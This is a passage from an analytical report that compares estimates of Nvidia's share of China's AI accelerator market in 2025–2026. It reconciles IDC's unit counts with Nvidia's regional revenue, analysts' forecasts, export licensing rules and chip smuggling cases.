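- systems that recommend products or posts to users, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt;
- exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the recipient or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier of the chips meets certain reporting requirements.

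Nvidia had reportedly set its own limit before the rule appeared. Downing reported on 9 November that Nvidia's cloud partners abroad had to reserve 51% of their capacity for customers outside China. If the quota applied to the number of chips, a partner with 10,000 could rent at most 4,900 to Chinese companies. The quota doesn't show how many chips the partners rented to them.

These restrictions came too late to affect IDC's count for the first half of 2026. Rentals may have lowered it, because a company that could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia had less need to buy weaker ones for its data centers in China. Some of the 44% decline could therefore be Chinese demand that moved abroad. Nvidia would still have earned money from that demand when the cloud companies bought their chips.

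### Where the revenue from diverted chips appears

Nvidia would normally record the sale of a diverted chip under the country of the company that first bought it. In the largest prosecution, an American manufacturer built the servers, so Nvidia would have recorded the chip sales under the United States, even if the servers later went to China.

Nvidia receives the original price, while the smugglers and dealers keep the mark-up. If Nvidia sells eight chips to a server maker for $400,000, and a dealer in China eventually sells the finished server for $2.8 million, Nvidia's revenue is still $400,000, and none of it is reported as coming from China. Nvidia could therefore truthfully report almost no data center processor sales to China while some of its best processors were reaching the country.

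Sales of chips that reached China without a licence are too small to detect in Nvidia's revenue from other countries. The $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025 would equal about 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025, and only part of that money would have gone to Nvidia. Orders from one American cloud company could routinely vary by much more than that.

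Smuggling is also unlikely to explain the $12.4 billion that Nvidia attributed to China in the first half of fiscal 2027. That figure would not include chips that intermediaries from other countries bought and diverted. Nvidia would count sales to a company headquartered in China that bought chips for use abroad and then moved them into the country without permission, but none of the quantities in the American cases clearly comes from such a purchase.

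## Analysts' estimates and a test of the count against the revenue

IDC's 34% is far above most other recent accounts of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. The brokerage Bernstein forecast about 8% for 2026, and Jensen Huang has put the share at zero. The investment bank Morgan Stanley and the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce have estimated Chinese suppliers' share of the market, which limits how large Nvidia's can be. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what each source counts.

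| Who | Claim | Period | Measure | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nvidia 34% | January to June 2026 | Units | Sells market data |
| Bernstein | Nvidia about 8% | 2026, forecast | Unstated, but not a share of IDC's units | Sells research to investors |
| TrendForce | All foreign suppliers 21% | 2026, forecast | AI server market, basis unstated | Sells market data |
| Morgan Stanley | Chinese suppliers 45% | 2026, forecast | Self-sufficiency, basis unstated | Recommends shares in Chinese chipmakers |
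| Jensen Huang | Nvidia zero | May 2026 | Probably new licensed sales of data center chips | Opposes the export controls |
| Xu Zhijun | Huawei probably ahead of Nvidia | Unstated, said in September 2026 | Whatever Huawei can count | Sells competing chips |

None of these is explicitly an estimate of computing power.

### Bernstein and TrendForce

Bernstein's forecast predates the American decision to allow H200 sales. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported it on 5 December 2025, three days before President Trump announced the decision. Bernstein estimated Nvidia's market share at 66% in 2024 and 54% in 2025, and expected Huawei to have about 50% and AMD about 12% in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the forecast, Chinese suppliers together would meet around 80% of demand.

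By June 2026, the Associated Press was reporting, in a story carried by ABC News, that Bernstein put Nvidia's 2025 share at about 40%, roughly level with Huawei's, and still forecast 8% for 2026. Bernstein may have revised its 2025 figure, or the two outlets may have used different measures. The earlier 54% figure, unlike the 40%, is very close to IDC's unit share of 55% for 2025.

Bernstein's 8% share for Nvidia must be based on money or on a narrower group of chips than IDC counts, unless one of the two firms is badly wrong. IDC expects accelerator shipments in China to grow 19% in 2026, from about 4 million to about 4.8 million. Eight percent of that would be roughly 380,000 units for the whole year, but IDC counted 678,000 from Nvidia by the end of June. Even if Nvidia had shipped nothing after that, its share for the year would be 14%. Bernstein also expected AMD to pass Nvidia. That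 did not happen in IDC's figures, where all GPU suppliers other than Nvidia shipped only 313,000 units combined.

Deng reported in June that TrendForce expected foreign suppliers to hold 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34% in 2025. TrendForce expected Chinese chip companies to hold 56%, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to make up the other 23%. By August it expected Chinese accelerators to take 90% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

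The 2025 figures are more useful here than the forecasts because they cover a completed year. IDC gave Nvidia and AMD a combined 59% of units in 2025, while TrendForce gave all foreign suppliers 34% of the market. With IDC's count of 1.65 million Chinese accelerators, a 34% foreign share would mean about 850,000 foreign ones, but IDC counted 2.36 million. The two firms' estimates therefore already differed before the 2026 count, by far more than rounding could explain. TrendForce says it covers the "high-end AI server market", so it may leave out about 1.5 million cheaper cards that IDC includes. It could also be measuring share by value rather than units.

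Tom's Hardware prints a table of 2025 shipments in which Nvidia has 2.2 million of 4 million units. The table is credited to TrendForce, but the figures almost certainly come from IDC, so they don't independently confirm IDC's numbers. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, attributes the same totals to IDC via Reuters, and they contradict TrendForce's own 34%.

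### Morgan Stanley and UBS

Morgan Stanley's is the only estimate that gives foreign chips a larger share of the market than IDC's count does. In a note of 8 October 2026, the bank estimated that China supplied 35% of its own AI chips in 2025 and would supply 45% in 2026, 68% in 2027 and 95% in 2030, according to 东方财富网. In IDC's count, Chinese suppliers had 41% of units in 2025 and between half and two thirds in the first half of 2026.

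Measuring by value instead of units could explain the difference if Chinese chips were cheaper on average than foreign ones. The definition of self-sufficiency could also explain it. Analysts may compare domestic supply with demand instead of deliveries, which would give a lower percentage because China was short of AI chips in 2026. For example, if Chinese companies wanted 267 accelerators but received 200, 120 of them domestic, domestic suppliers would have 60% of shipments but meet 45% of demand.

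Morgan Stanley's estimates support its advice to investors. In *China's AI Accelerators*, the bank recommended shares in the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon and Iluvatar and forecast self-sufficiency of 86% by 2030, nine points below the October figure. The forecast for 2027 depends on Chinese factories making far more advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory than they do now. The 45% estimate for 2026 could still be right, but it is a poor basis for correcting a count of units.

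The Swiss bank UBS made a more cautious forecast in December 2025. Its article *Look beyond US-China tensions in China markets*, which recommended Chinese shares, estimated that local AI chips could reach a 50% share in China's data centers by 2027. By IDC's count, Chinese suppliers had reached about that level or passed it by the middle of 2026.

### Huang and Xu

According to Tom's Hardware, Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia's share was zero. That was true of licensed H200 sales, which had not yet brought in any revenue, but it would be false of Nvidia's business as a whole, since customers based in China spent $4.55 billion in the quarter to April.

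A fall in Nvidia's market share from 95% before the export controls to zero also helps Huang's case against them. But Bernstein's estimate of 66% for 2024 suggests that Nvidia had already lost a good deal of the market while it could still sell the H20.

Xu's claim, quoted by 东方财富网, was more careful because it covered only the data Huawei could gather. Huawei sells Ascend chips and benefits if customers see them as the market leader.

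Xu and IDC could both be right. IDC's count put Nvidia ahead by 106,000 units, or 16% of Nvidia's shipments. If Huawei did not know about that many Nvidia cards, perhaps because small dealers or smugglers had sold them, Ascend would have appeared to lead. Xu may also have been using newer data. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Huawei's shipments rose by about 14% while Nvidia's fell by about 31%, so Huawei could have taken the lead during the summer.

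### One market, different shares

A hypothetical market of 100 accelerators shows how far unit share and value share can differ. Suppose Nvidia ships 34, matching its 34% share in IDC's count, and its competitors ship the other 66 at an average price of $12,000, for $792,000 in revenue.

| Average price of Nvidia's 34 units | Spending on Nvidia | Nvidia's unit share | Nvidia's value share |
|---|---|---|---|
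| $5,000 | $170,000 | 34% | 18% |
| $12,000 | $408,000 | 34% | 34% |
| $25,000 | $850,000 | 34% | 52% |

Price alone can hardly explain the gap between IDC's 34% and Bernstein's 8%. If competitors' chips averaged $12,000, Nvidia's would have to average about $2,000, less than a good gaming card costs. If Nvidia's averaged $5,000, competitors' would have to average nearly $30,000, which seems too high for a group that includes small, cheap chips for running models. Bernstein probably also left out many of the cards that IDC counted, or expected Nvidia to do worse than it did.

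The same arithmetic applies to Xu's remark. Nvidia shipped 1.19 times as many units as Huawei, so Huawei had the larger share of spending if its average price was more than 19% higher. If Nvidia's units averaged $5,000, Huawei would have had the larger share at an average of $6,000.

Shares of computing power would also be different. An H20 costs two or three times as much as an RTX Pro 5000 but has a lower performance rating under the American rules. A supplier that switched from H20s to RTX cards could therefore lose market share by value while its share of computing power, measured by that rating, went up.

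### What 678,000 chips would cost

The three Nvidia prices in the example are close to those of real products. $5,000 is slightly above the price of an RTX Pro 5000 workstation card, $12,000 is within the reported range for the H20, and $25,000 is a little below the reported price of the H200. The table multiplies IDC's whole count by each price and compares the results with Nvidia's figures for the two quarters from late January to 26 July 2026. The Graphics segment includes gaming and workstation cards.

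| Average price | Closest product | Value of 678,000 units | Share of China revenue ($12.4 billion) | Share of worldwide Graphics revenue ($15.0 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | RTX Pro 5000 | $3.4 billion | 27% | 23% |
| $12,000 | H20 | $8.1 billion | 65% | 54% |
| $25,000 | H200 | $17.0 billion | 136% | 113% |

An average price of $25,000 is impossible if Nvidia recorded the sales under China, because revenue from the chips would exceed its total revenue from customers based there. An average of $12,000 fits within the total, but no permitted product matches it. The H20 is the obvious candidate, but Nvidia's sales of all Hopper data center chips to China were below $0.9 billion, too little for 678,000 chips at that price. An average of $5,000 also fits, and leaves about $9 billion of revenue from China for networking equipment, cards in PCs, and chips that Chinese companies used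 or resold abroad.

Whether the middle price of $12,000 fits Nvidia's revenue depends on when server makers bought the cards. If they typically bought them a quarter before IDC counted them, the shipments should be compared with revenue from the quarters ending in January and April 2026. Nvidia's revenue from China in those quarters was about $7.6 billion, assuming it earned equal amounts in the October and January quarters. At $12,000 each, the 678,000 chips would have cost about $8.1 billion, more than Nvidia's total revenue from China in that period.

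A mix of cheap cards and smuggled chips could also produce a high average price. If permitted cards sold for $5,000 and smuggled chips for $30,000, an average of $12,000 would require 28% of the units, or about 190,000, to be smuggled. That is close to the highest published estimate of smuggling, and IDC would have had to count nearly every smuggled chip. With 70,000 smuggled chips, the median estimate, the average would be about $7,600.

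IDC's figures for 2025 provide a stricter test. Dividing Nvidia's revenue from China by the number of units gives the maximum average revenue per accelerator, which assumes that Nvidia sold nothing else there.

| Period | Nvidia units (IDC) | Revenue from China in the nearest two quarters | Maximum average per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.21 million | $13.6 billion | $11,300 |
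| Second half of 2025 | 0.99 million | $6.0 billion | $6,100 |
| First half of 2026 | 0.68 million | $12.4 billion | $18,300 |

The second half of 2025 is the most informative period. Nvidia received at most about $6,100 per unit, or $6,500 allowing for rounding, and the true figure must be lower because its revenue from China also included graphics cards for gaming PCs and networking equipment. An H20 costs far more than that, so either most of the million units were cheaper models, or Nvidia had sold them earlier, or it recorded the sales under other countries.

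The test gives a similar result for all of 2025. At $12,000 each, the 2.2 million cards that IDC counted that year would have cost $26.4 billion, but Nvidia's revenue from China in fiscal 2026 was $19.7 billion, according to edgar.tools. The gap therefore existed before Nvidia's shipments fell in 2026, and a lower average price or something else must explain it.

### Explanations for the gap

Nvidia's documented H200 sales account for at most about 33,000 units. The table lists six possible explanations for the remaining 645,000 and the evidence to expect for each. More than one could be true.

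| Explanation | Evidence to expect | Seen so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap cards that Nvidia books outside Data Center | Strong workstation sales, and many RTX cards inside Chinese servers | The strong sales, yes, but no count of cards in servers |
| Stock that Nvidia sold earlier | Billions of dollars' worth of unused chips in China at the end of 2025 | No |
| Sales that Nvidia records under other countries | Foreign server makers delivering large numbers of Nvidia cards to China | Nvidia's regional revenue is too coarse to show it |
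| Unlicensed chips | Prosecutions, seizures and a busy black market | Yes, but for far fewer chips |
| Wide scope in IDC's count | A higher Nvidia share than in narrower counts, in 2025 as well as 2026 | Yes |
| Error in IDC's count | Large revisions, or other data that contradict the total | No clear sign |

Worldwide revenue from Nvidia's Graphics segment rose by $5.1 billion, or 52%, between the first half of fiscal 2026 and the first half of fiscal 2027. That growth is large enough to include several hundred thousand cheap cards for Chinese servers, although 678,000 cards at $5,000 each would equal two thirds of it. The card sales need not all have added to the growth, because Chinese companies may have bought many such cards in 2025 too.

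Nvidia's shipments fell by about 31% in the half-year after the reported Chinese instruction of September 2025 against the RTX Pro 6000D, which gives some further support to the view that RTX cards made up much of IDC's count. The decline could also have had other causes, including tighter memory supplies and more competition from Huawei.

Delays between Nvidia's sales and IDC's count matter less over a longer period, because a chip sold in one half-year can be counted in the next. IDC's figures add up to about 2.88 million Nvidia units from January 2025 to June 2026. Nvidia's H20 and H200 sales to China from late January 2025 to July 2026 would account for at most about 500,000 of those units, assuming a price of $10,000 per H20.

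If H20s sold before then made up the other 2.4 million, they would have cost about $24 billion. Nvidia's revenue from China in fiscal 2025 was $25.0 billion. Chinese companies would have had to store almost a full year's purchases and install them gradually during a shortage. Some delay in installation is likely, but it cannot explain most of the count.

Counting Nvidia cards that reached China in Taiwanese companies' servers, with their sales recorded under other countries, would raise the maximum average price in the 2025 test but would not identify the type of chip. This explanation is also unnecessary for the first half of 2026, when revenue from China was more than enough to cover cheap cards.

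Nvidia's regional revenue varies too much between quarters for such sales to be visible in it. Revenue from customers based in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion in the April 2026 quarter to $27.0 billion in the next, while revenue from the United States fell 6%.

Smuggled chips probably account for a larger share of the shipments' value than of the units. If IDC counted 70,000 smuggled chips worth $30,000 each and 608,000 other cards worth $5,000 each, the smuggled chips would be 10% of the units but 41% of the value. They would make up an even larger share of the computing power available for training advanced models.

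**Wide scope or error**

The cheap-card explanation works only if IDC counts more than high-end chips. The comparison with TrendForce suggests that IDC includes many more foreign cards than TrendForce does, and IDC's published server definitions would allow this.

An error in IDC's count large enough to replace this explanation would be extraordinary. If only 33,000 H200s and 70,000 smuggled chips had shipped, IDC's count would be more than six times the true number. IDC would also have to have made a similar mistake in 2025, when its figures were just as hard to reconcile with sales of the H20 alone. Smaller errors are quite possible, particularly because IDC must estimate how many cards are in servers whose makers have reasons to say little about them.

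An IDC estimate of Nvidia's share of spending would help distinguish these possibilities. A share below a fifth would point to RTX cards, while a share near half would mean that IDC had counted many expensive chips that neither Nvidia's licensed sales nor the known smuggling cases can account for.
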